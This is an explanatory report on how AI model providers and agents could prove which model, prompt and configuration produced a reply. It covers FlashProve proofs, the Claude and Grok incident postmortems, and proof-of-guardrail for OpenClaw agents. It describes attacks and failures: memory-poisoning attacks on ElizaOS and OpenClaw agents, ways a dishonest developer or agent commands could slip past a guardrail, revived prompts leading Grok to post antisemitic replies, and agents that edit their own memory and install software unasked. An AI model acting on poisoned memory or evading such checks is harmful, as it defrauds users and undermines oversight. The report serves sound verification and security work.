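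Spread over its lifetime, the commitment adds almost no computing time per request. One GPU working at 110 tokens a second would need nearly five years to prove 16 million full-length requests. Most of the computing time goes into the proofs. If the refund shop handled 1,000 full-length requests a day, its provider would spend about 2.6 hours of GPU time a day on proofs and send the shop nearly 19 gigabytes of data. Since the provider makes each proof after the reply, it could save money by proving only disputed refunds or a random sample.

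The speed of 110 tokens a second also depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests, which takes about 221 to 226 seconds to prove, but only 17 tokens a second for a single request. A shop that wanted proof before releasing each payment would wait about a minute for a full-length request.

The overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to vLLM running the same model on eight GPUs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this baseline is the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. A server processes a prompt more efficiently than it generates a reply, so the overhead relative to all of a service's computation would probably be lower, though it would still be far too high for routine use.

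FlashProve is nonetheless much faster than some earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's technical report, in which VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds at its top speed. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model, but it hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't easily compare its system with FlashProve.

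For an agent, FlashProve's tightest restriction is length. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words. The refund agent's page of instructions could take up half of that before the customer has typed anything. An agent also calls its model several times per case, and the text usually grows with each call as tool results come in, so most real runs wouldn't fit.

FlashProve's own security has some gaps too. The team used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove the protocol sound. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The fast verifier has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Infobae also reports that the time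 it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, and this version doesn't address that risk.

### Why none of the 192 replies matched

FlashProve's technical documentation reports a test on 192 stored replies produced by ordinary floating-point inference. The researchers compared every token in each reply with the token the integer model scored highest at that position. According to Ticong, none of the replies matched at every position. The researchers didn't run the full cryptographic check on these replies.

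This result doesn't show whether the two versions nearly always choose the same token or differ widely, because a single different token prevents a full match. Suppose the two versions agreed on 99% of tokens, independently at each position. A 500-token reply would then match in full with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and 192 such replies would contain one or two full matches on average. If they agreed on 98% of tokens, the chance of even one full match among the 192 would be below 1%.

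A provider therefore can't keep its usual serving software and add strict proofs later. An honest provider that generated replies with floating-point arithmetic would fail the exact check nearly every time, as would one that had swapped the model, so a failed proof would be as uninformative as a failed hash match. To pass, the provider would have to generate its replies with the integer model.

FlashProve also offers a looser check, which accepts some tokens that aren't the integer model's first choice. How much this proves depends on the limits set for it. In the lamp case, the payment scores three points below the best option. If the limit allowed a gap that large, a dishonest provider could insert the payment by hand and the reply would still pass. The looser check shows that the model could plausibly have given a reply, but not how the provider produced it.

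Ticong points out two other things a customer must check before relying on a proof. The commitment must come from someone the customer trusts to say which model it belongs to, just as a reference value must come from outside the system under test. And a proof covers only the token positions someone chose to check. Anthropic's main benchmark checked one generated token per request. When the researchers checked every token in the reply, they measured no difference in speed, so a customer has little reason to accept a proof that covers only some of them.

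Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and hasn't announced plans to use it in its commercial services. For now, FlashProve is evidence that such proofs are possible for a large model under conditions that few services meet.

### What has to be equal for the replies to be equal

For equal hashes to imply equal replies, a developer would have to fix several things that a weights-and-prompt hash leaves open:

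- The whole input, token by token. This includes the customer's message, the agent's memory, every tool result, and details such as today's date if the scaffold inserts it.
- The rule for choosing tokens, which means either greedy decoding or the same sampling settings with the same seed and the same generator.
- The arithmetic, including the numerical precision, the version of the inference software and usually the type of GPU.
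- The effect of load and caching on that arithmetic.

A developer could put the sampling settings and software versions in a configuration file and hash it, much as Tinfoil does with the command that starts its inference server. Server load can't be fixed in a file because it changes from one second to the next. The developer can only keep it from affecting the output, by using batch-invariant kernels, batches of a constant shape or integer arithmetic. For an agent, these conditions must hold at every step, because one changed token in the first step can alter the tool call in the second.

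Few shops need exact reproducibility for everyday work. If two copies of the refund agent give the same answers with the same probabilities, they will treat customers alike on average, even if the wording varies. Exact reproducibility is more useful in a dispute. If the shop has kept a full record of the inputs, an auditor can replay the case and see whether the approved agent makes the disputed payment. Proofs like FlashProve's could support the same check by an auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about verification, describes a related use, in which an auditor who knows which version is running can tell whether earlier evaluation results still apply to it.

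But a reproducible reply can still be wrong. In the lamp case, greedy decoding happens to help because the unwanted payment has the lowest score. Suppose another customer's description of the damage raises the payment's score to 2.1, while passing the case to staff scores 2 and asking for a photograph scores 0. The agent would pay in about 49% of such cases at T = 1 and in all of them at temperature zero.

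Determinism also helps a fraudster who finds that wording. With random sampling, the trick works about half the time, and the failures might alert staff. With greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic, the fraudster can send the same message from a new account and be sure of getting the same $400, as long as nothing else in the agent's input has changed. The hashes would match each time, and if the request fitted within FlashProve's limits, the provider could supply a valid proof that the approved model had made each payment.

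## Claude and Grok: faults traced to serving software and prompts

Agents can also misbehave because software breaks or companies change their prompts. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, each explained publicly why their systems had misbehaved for hours or weeks. They traced the faults mostly to serving software, scaffolds and prompts, and neither blamed swapped or altered weights. These incidents are therefore a good test of which faults each kind of hash would have revealed.

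### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. In early August 2025, users began to complain that the replies had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults.

One was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's routing software sent some short requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across servers increased the share, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests were misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service the share never rose above 0.18%.

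About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests misrouted was much smaller, but an agent sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have about a one in three chance of being affected. In practice the chances weren't independent, because a user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got far more bad replies than others. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on September 18.

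On August 25 Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted until August 28 on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until September 2 on Sonnet 4. In *Anthropic status*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) cites an earlier company notice that the trouble on the Opus models lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic did not say what share of requests the fault affected, only that "a small subset" of users might have seen such output.

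The remaining fault was in the code that picks tokens. Anthropic splits each large model across many TPU chips, and finding the most probable tokens across them takes time, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k. The shortcut may miss some improbable tokens, but it should always find the most probable one. A bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made it miss that token too.

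The compiler bug existed before the complaints began. In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, which also hid the compiler bug. On August 26, 2025 (August 25 in another passage of the postmortem), they deployed a rewrite that dealt with the rounding problem and removed the workaround.

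In the lamp case at T = 1, the refund agent passes the claim to staff in 84.4% of cases and pays the $400 in 4.2%. If the software loses the top option, the other two share all the probability, and the chance of a payment rises to 27%.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on September 12, after finding complaints that fitted the bug. It couldn't reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic didn't say what share of requests this bug affected either.

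Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations on its releases and tries them on a small group first. These tests missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so such mistakes barely affect the scores. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with the traffic change. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

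The company says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. With an attestation like Tinfoil's, customers could have checked part of that claim, because a matching weights hash would have ruled out a quantized copy. But the hash would presumably have matched for the whole six weeks, even though the replies were bad.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model. The same problems affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API, through which developers call the model directly. A developer who called Opus 4.6 with their own scaffold therefore got the usual quality while Claude Code users were complaining about the same model. Willison (2026), writing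 under the same title, concludes that the harness (another word for the scaffold) caused the problems, not the models.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium effort, but it misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It told users about the change within the program, and they could switch back, but most stayed at medium. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

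The second change began on March 26 and lasted 15 days. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for previous edits are available at each step. To save computing costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The bug changed the text the model received without changing the model or its standing instructions.

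Human reviewers, automated code review and several layers of tests all missed this bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, so Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later reran its code-review tool on the faulty change, and the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6.

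On April 16 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy. The line was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. In one evaluation, the added line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

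A prompt hash would have changed on April 16, but the new value would have been approved, because Anthropic wrote, tested and deliberately released the line. A customer who compared the running prompt's hash with the latest published value would have seen a match on all four days.

### What changed in Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions in xAI's own apps and replies to people who tag it on X. In May 2025 the version on X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat quotes xAI as saying that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Neowin, xAI didn't say who made the change but acknowledged that the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized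 modification'* adds that xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

Nobody outside xAI could compare the May wording with an official version, because the company hadn't published one. xAI then put its prompts on GitHub and promised that the public could review every change. It also promised stricter internal checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

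A prompt hash is best suited to catching faults like the May edit. Someone changed the prompt without approval, so its hash would no longer have matched the approved one. But the check works only if the approved hash is itself protected, and someone who could bypass the prompt's review might also have been able to replace that hash. If the hashes had been in a public log like Tinfoil's, the replacement would at least have left a trace.

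In July there were two changes within about a day and a half. The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* that xAI added lines to the published prompts on the evening of Sunday, July 6. One instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025).

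At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that runs before the bot replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's account that the update accidentally reactivated a set of discarded instructions. For 16 hours, these instructions affected how Grok processed people's posts, and it produced antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler before xAI switched it off on X. The company said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

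xAI also used ablation to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, Grok gave priority to earlier posts in a thread and reinforced whatever leanings they contained, including hate speech. So the harm depended on the posts as well as the instructions, and the same lines might have done little damage in a thread about gardening.

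Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found no trace of the line about offending people in the history of the published prompts. Another revived instruction warned against blind deference to mainstream media. A similar warning, which Fortune describes, was already public in the May prompt. Anyone who read only the published files would have known some of Grok's instructions, but not the one xAI listed first among the causes.

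It is unclear how much the published lines of July 6 contributed. xAI blamed the unpublished ones, but it hasn't released its experiments, and PBS points out that the "politically incorrect" instruction was in force when the posts appeared. *The New York Times* later tested the effect of the published prompts alone. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using prompts xAI had published at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt but took a position under the July 6 prompt. Both prompts were official, so each would have passed a hash check while it was in use.

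A few days later xAI explained two further problems, with its new model Grok 4 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Grok has no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When someone asked what it thought, it searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis, and The Decoder (2025) reports that it was also working on a fix to the model itself. The offending words came from a web page, so the model could repeat them without any file changing.

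### The stored template and the text finally sent

The system prompts xAI publishes are templates with gaps that software fills in for each request. xAI lists them on GitHub as files in Jinja, a common template language. *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* (大林AI, 2025) reproduces the Grok 3 template, in which one line has a gap for the current date. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* reproduces a sentence about searching the web that appears only if search is on, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations that appears only if memory is on.

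Two such switches allow four versions of the text, and with a new date every day, one unchanged template produces 1,460 different prompts in a year, each with its own hash. Details about the user multiply that number. In December 2024, according to Willison in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. The software may also add descriptions of the available tools, which at least one developer leaves out of its public prompt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). When Grok replies on X, its input also includes the posts it is replying to.

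A prompt hash can therefore cover either the stored template or the text finally sent to the model. A hash of the template stays the same across requests, so a company can publish it in advance, but it doesn't cover anything the software adds later. In July the old instructions came from code, and the template file may well have been unchanged, in which case its hash would have matched for all 16 hours. A hash of the text finally sent covers every added word, including those instructions, but it changes with each user and date, so nobody can publish the expected value in advance.

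An auditor could combine the two:

1. For each request, the company records the hash of the full text sent to the model, along with the date, user details, posts and other values that the software filled in.
2. The auditor takes the published template and the published code that fills it in, supplies the recorded values, and rebuilds the text.
3. The auditor hashes the rebuilt text and compares it with the recorded hash.

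For a reply from July 8, the rebuilt text would have lacked the old instructions, and the hashes would have differed. This check works only if the company honestly records the values or trusted hardware records them. It also lets the auditor see users' details and posts, which may be private.

A harmless difference in spacing would break the match, as with the stray space in the shop's system prompt. With a template, engineers can even prove that such a change is harmless. In Grok's files, the markers that open the optional passages contain a hyphen, which makes the software delete any spaces or line breaks just before them. Adding a space there would change the template's hash, but the model would receive exactly the same text.

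Differences in wording cause similar trouble. xAI's statement about July prints one of the old prompt lines as both "You tell like it is" and "You tell it like it is", and only one of these versions can produce the right hash.

### Which hashes would have changed

None of the companies' accounts includes a hash, so the table is based on what the companies said they had changed. "Serving code" here means the routing software, the inference server with its configuration, and the scaffold. A dagger marks an answer inferred from a company's account.

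| Fault | Would a weights hash have changed? | Would a prompt hash have changed? | Would a measurement of the serving code have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: short requests sent to long-context servers | No† | No† | Yes for the router†, no for the model servers† |
| Claude: faulty TPU configuration | No† | No† | Yes, if it covered the configuration |
| Claude: most probable token lost | No† | No† | Yes |
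| Claude Code: lower default effort | No† | No† | Yes† |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | No† | No† | Yes |
| Claude Code: length limits | No† | Yes | Yes, if the prompt ships with the code† |
| Grok, May 14, 2025: unauthorized edit | No† | Yes | Only if it covered the prompt† |
| Grok, July 6, 2025: new published lines | No† | Yes | Only if it covered the prompt† |
| Grok, July 7, 2025: old instructions revived | No | No for the template†, yes for the text sent | Yes |
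| Grok 4, July 2025: web meme repeated | No† | No† | No† |

A weights hash would have missed all ten faults. A prompt hash would have changed in three cases, however the company computed it. But in two of those the company had approved the new wording and would presumably have published the new hash with it, so only the May 14 edit would have failed a check against an up-to-date reference value.

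Measuring the serving code does better, but it raises many false alarms because every ordinary release also changes the measurement. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to version 2.1.116 in the ten days to April 20, 2026. A customer who treated each new hash as a warning would soon stop checking. The lost-token fault would have been particularly hard to interpret this way, because the measurement would have changed on the day engineers deployed what they believed was a repair, while the faulty compiler had been in use for months.

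A dated public record of the measurements would be more useful than a pass-or-fail result. Users who noticed worse replies from August 25 could have seen that Anthropic had changed its TPU servers that day. Anthropic knew when it had released each change, but by its own account it had no clear way to connect the complaints to those changes.

The long-context servers in the routing error presumably ran what Anthropic intended, so each would have matched its own reference value. To catch the error, a customer's software would have had to identify the configuration meant to handle the request and reject an answer from any other, even an approved one.

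The public record of Grok's prompts also has gaps. Willison criticized xAI in July 2025 for updating the published prompts by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page still listed the last update as November 18, 2025. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records an investigation in March 2026, and OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) records an episode that August, which xAI called a temporary bug. An outsider can't tell from the repository alone whether a prompt change contributed to either incident.

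Asking the chatbot for its prompt is also unreliable. When a user tried this with Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, it refused, and later attempts produced what looked like parts of a prompt. Willison first took the refusal for a deliberate block, then thought it might be a display fault. He also considered that Grok might have searched the web and found the published prompt for the ordinary Grok 4. In that case, the text would have matched the public file without showing what prompt Grok 4 Heavy was using.

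## OpenClaw: an agent whose prompt and memory load after the measurement

xAI's engineers wrote Grok's prompts, so the company could at least have published a hash of each version. That is harder with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw assembles its prompt from text files, and the agent rewrites some of those files as it works. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran OpenClaw inside a trusted execution environment and gave users a signed proof for its replies. The proof covers the safety filter around the agent. It doesn't cover the agent's own instructions and memory, which load after the measurement.

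### What the signed proof covers

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks the ones it classes as unsafe. A developer can claim to use one, but someone chatting with the agent can't see whether it runs. Publishing the whole agent would settle the question, but developers often treat their system prompts as trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the system into a public part, which the platform measures, and a private part, which it doesn't:

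1. The developer packs the guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program and publishes the code. Amazon's Nitro system, which provides the trusted execution environment, hashes the wrapper as it loads.
2. The developer then loads the private agent, including its system prompt.
3. A user sends a message. Inside the wrapper, a small local server is the agent's only route to a language model, and it passes every input, tool call and output through the guardrail.
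4. The wrapper hashes the message and the reply together. Amazon's system signs a document containing this hash and the measurement of the wrapper.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and hashes the message and reply to see whether they are the ones in the document.

The table applies this to the refund agent, assuming the shop used the same models as the experiment.

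| Part of the system | Does the signed document cover it? |
|---|---|
| Guardrail code and settings | Yes |
| Wrapper, including the list of outside services it calls | Yes |
| The reply | Yes |
| The customer's message | Yes in the full design, no in the Telegram demonstration |
| System prompt and memory | No |
| Weights of GPT-5.1, the agent's model | No, because it runs on an outside server |
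| Weights of Llama Guard 3, the guardrail's model | No, for the same reason |
| Tool results | No, though they pass through the wrapper |

This is almost the reverse of a weights-and-prompt hash. In the earlier notation, the proof fixes part of c, the serving configuration, but not W, s or m. The developer could raise the refund limit in the private prompt from $100 to $10,000, and every later proof would still verify.

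Even the guardrail is only partly verified. Llama Guard 3 is a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the wrapper reaches it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. The proof shows that the wrapper requested Llama Guard 3 from OpenRouter. To know which weights produced the response, the user would need an attestation like Tinfoil's from the server running the model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these services.

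The Telegram demonstration proves less than the full design because it signs the reply without the question. In the example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. That reply repeats enough of the question to be hard to misuse. But if the agent had replied "Yes, that's fine", a dishonest developer could have shown that reply and its valid signature under a different question.

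### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues tested the implementation by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply shown to the user in another 100. The verification detected the tampering in all 210 trials.

The perfect score was unsurprising, as it was for the checkpoint that Nguyen and Husain simulated, because each test changed something that a hash or signature covers. The tests show that the code does what its designers intended. None of them changed the agent's private prompt or memory, and this verification could not have caught such a change.

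Making the proof takes far less computation than making one with FlashProve. Running inside the enclave slowed the guardrails and the replies by 25% to 38%. In one test, the average reply took 2.8 seconds to generate, up from about 2.05. Signing added roughly a tenth of a second, and checking the proof took the user 5 milliseconds. The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, which matches the average of the two measurements from one of its datasets, but all four measurements average about 30%.

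The server costs more because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory. The experiment used a machine that rents for $0.192 an hour, while an ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw rents for $0.0104 an hour. Over a 30-day month, they cost about $138 and $7.50.

### A guardrail that runs and still misses

Jin and colleagues also measured how well the guardrails worked. On ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations labelled for harmful content, Llama Guard 3 missed about 46 of every 100 unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and about 41 of every 100 items it flagged as unsafe were safe (a precision of 0.59).

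False alarms would make up a larger share of flagged messages where unsafe messages are rare. The guardrail wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe items. If the refund shop received 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, the same rates would give 54 correct alarms, 46 misses and about 1,090 false alarms. The shop could prove to anyone that its guardrail had checked every message, even if staff had learned to ignore the flags because most were false.

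The other guardrail, Loki, extracts factual claims from a reply and checks them by searching the web. It caught 81% of the non-factual items but also flagged 39% of the factual ones.

Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can try out wordings in private until a harmful reply gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers this way and still presents a valid proof. They warn that the proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

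The private agent might also interfere with the guardrail directly. OpenClaw can run commands, and a command run inside the enclave with enough access could bypass the filter without changing the measurement taken at launch. *ClawGuard*, a summary from Sahara AI, where most of the team works, therefore limits its assurance to cases where the agent cannot run arbitrary commands in the enclave. The paper suggests letting developers load text, but not executable code, into the enclave after the measurement. That would protect the guardrail, but the text could still change what the agent decides.

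### The files OpenClaw reads and rewrites

An OpenClaw agent's instructions and memory are plain text files in a folder called the workspace. On the first turn of a new session, OpenClaw copies the main files into the system prompt. The table shows what the files hold and when they load, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and *Memory overview*.

| File | Contents | When it loads | Can the agent change it? |
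|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | operating instructions | every session | yes, though the documentation conflicts |
| SOUL.md | persona, tone and boundaries | every session | yes |
| USER.md | the user's preferences, written as directives | every session | yes |
| MEMORY.md | lasting facts and decisions | private sessions with the owner | yes |
| Daily notes, one file per day | observations and running context | today's and yesterday's, after the user resets the session | yes |

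OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about who writes AGENTS.md, the file closest to a conventional system prompt. *Memory architecture* lists it as written only by humans. But the *AGENTS.md template*, the text a new agent starts with, instructs the agent to update AGENTS.md or a relevant skill file when it learns a lesson. The template also lets the agent edit MEMORY.md "freely" in private sessions with its owner. *Default AGENTS.md* instructs the agent to keep SOUL.md current and to tell the user if it changes the file.

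In practice, the agents edit these files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes several agents that a research group at Northeastern University runs, and notes that an agent can read, edit and extend any of the files. Some of the lab's agents installed an email system without being told how, then wrote down the setup so that it would survive a restart.

Memory also changes when nobody is talking to the agent. A scheduled process called dreaming, which is on by default, reviews recent notes and merges those that have proved useful into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save anything important to the day's notes before it shortens a long conversation to save space. An agent measured on Monday may therefore start Tuesday with a different prompt, even if its owner hasn't touched it since.

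### One note about a broken lamp

Suppose the shop's manager runs the refund agent on OpenClaw and passes claims to it in her own private session. The $100 limit is in AGENTS.md. On Monday a customer asks for $400 for a broken lamp, order 5521. The courier has admitted dropping the parcel, so the manager approves the refund, and the agent writes in MEMORY.md: "Manager approves $400 refunds for broken lamps."

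On Thursday a different customer claims $400 for a lamp. In the earlier lamp example, paying scored 0 and the other two options scored 3 and 1. Suppose the note raises the score for paying to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Pass to staff | 84.4% | 26.0% |
| Ask for a photograph | 11.4% | 3.5% |
| Pay the $400 | 4.2% | 70.5% |

These probabilities are for a temperature of 1. At temperature zero, the agent would always pass the claim to staff without the note and always pay it with the note. The weights and AGENTS.md, including its $100 rule, are the same as on Monday, so both hashes match. A hash of the final text sent to the model would differ, but as with Grok's templates, nobody can publish that value in advance. A polite message confirming a refund isn't harmful content, so Llama Guard 3 shouldn't flag it either.

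The agent turned one decision into a general policy without anyone attacking it. OpenClaw's documentation advises that notes like this should record when they apply, when they expire and who is behind them. "Manager approved $400 on order 5521 only, because the courier dropped it" would have done much less damage. But even a careful note is only text that the model may misread. The documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and recommends approval settings and other hard controls to enforce it.

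Proof-of-guardrail could be useful here if the shop chose a different guardrail. A few lines of code in the wrapper could refuse any payment above $100 unless staff had approved that order. An outsider can read the rule in a minute, and the proof would show that it ran. Thursday's payment would fail whatever MEMORY.md contained. Smaller mistakes would still get through. A note saying customers needn't send photographs could cost the shop $100 at a time without breaking the rule.

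### Experiments with altered memory

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested the effect of tampering with an agent's memory. They used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In one trial on a test network, a user asked the agent to send tokens to a named recipient. The agent sent them to a different address because the researchers had changed its stored history.

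They then built a benchmark with more than 500 attack cases and compared altered memory with malicious text planted in outside data. Planted text almost never worked against the strongest model they tested, but altered memory still worked in 55.1% of cases. The researchers think this is because models treat their own history as trustworthy, so a false entry there looks less suspicious than a strange instruction on a web page. Warnings in the system prompt helped much less against altered memory than against planted text.

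Training helped more. When Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open-weight model on examples of altered memory, the attacks' success rate on simple, single-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so only the original, more vulnerable model would match the old hash.

The models in that study are old by now, but newer ones have the same problem. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested OpenClaw itself with four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the four, attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time when the agent's files were clean and 44.2% on average after someone had altered its knowledge, identity or installed skills. Depending on the model, the agents accepted 87.5% to 100% of the false additions to their knowledge.

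Both experiments measure how often deliberate attacks succeed, so the shop can't use them to estimate how often a note written carelessly but in good faith will cause a wrong refund. But they show that stored text alone can greatly change what an agent does.

### Web pages and tool results

An agent with no memory would still read text that nobody could have hashed beforehand. The refund agent handling the lamp claim might open the courier's tracking page. If the courier has mixed up two parcels and the page lists the lamp as damaged in transit, the agent may pay for a lamp that arrived intact. The hashes would still match, and with proof-of-guardrail the signature would be valid too.

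A mistake on a web page usually affects one case, but if the agent writes it down, the note may load again in later sessions and affect many more. OpenClaw's developers designed their memory system with this in mind. According to OpenClaw, the software labels each memory entry by origin, such as the owner, the agent or an untrusted source. Once a tool returns web content, everything the agent writes until the next user message counts as untrusted. Dreaming can't move untrusted entries into MEMORY.md, however often the agent looks them up. The agent can still find them by searching, but they are marked as untrusted.

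This depends on each tool declaring that its results come from the network. The shop's order lookup might return a complaint that a customer typed into a web form. If the lookup doesn't declare its results as network content, OpenClaw treats the agent's summary of the complaint as the agent's own work. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* also acknowledges that the software can't fully track changes made through shell commands or by other programs.

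The labels record where a note came from, not whether it is right. The note about broken lamps came from a conversation with the manager, so it would count as trusted.

### Hashing the memory as well

If memory can change a decision this much, the shop could hash the memory files too. OpenClaw already hashes one of them, MEMORY.md, to detect changes. When dreaming starts preparing a new version of the file, it records the current file's hash, then checks it again just before replacing the file. If the hash has changed, someone has edited the file in the meantime, so dreaming abandons the rewrite and tries to append its additions instead.

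That check works because nothing else should change the file during a single rewrite, so any change is a reason to stop. Over a week of ordinary work, the file is supposed to change, so there is no fixed hash to compare it against. If the shop handles 1,000 claims a day and each adds a line to memory, the hash changes 1,000 times a day, and the hashes alone can't distinguish the change that added the lamp note from the other 999.

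The shop could make the workspace read-only, so that its files had fixed hashes. The agent would then behave more like the one the developer tested, particularly if those tests began with the same files. But it would also forget things the shop wants it to remember, such as that a customer had claimed for the same lamp last week. As a compromise, the shop could freeze the files that state policy and let only the notes about customers change.

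The files also differ from what the model receives. By default, OpenClaw limits most files to 20,000 characters each when it loads them, so a hash of a long MEMORY.md covers lines that never reached the model. A hash can also miss text that the model does receive. OpenClaw stores standing intents, reminders it inserts when a message matches a trigger, in a database outside the workspace, so adding a reminder to "approve lamp claims quickly" would not change a hash of the whole workspace folder.

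A hash is more useful as a label for something a person has reviewed. Each time dreaming rewrites MEMORY.md, OpenClaw saves the old version and adds a summary of the changes to a diary file. The manager could read the changes each morning and record the hash of the version she accepted. If a refund went wrong on Thursday, an investigator could tell whether the agent had started from that version. If the manager watched the agent's behavior instead, she would have trouble interpreting changes in it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents lack the baselines needed to tell a malicious shift from legitimate adaptation. An agent that pays more lamp claims this month may have a bad note in its memory, or it may be responding correctly to a change in the supplier's packaging.

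*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) assumes that an attacker can write anything to the agent's memory. It keeps a separate ledger of the safety-critical actions the system actually carried out, instead of inspecting the memory. Each entry records the action, what it concerned and its place in the sequence, along with a code computed with a secret key and the code from the previous entry. Someone without the key can't forge an entry, and deleting one from the middle breaks the chain.

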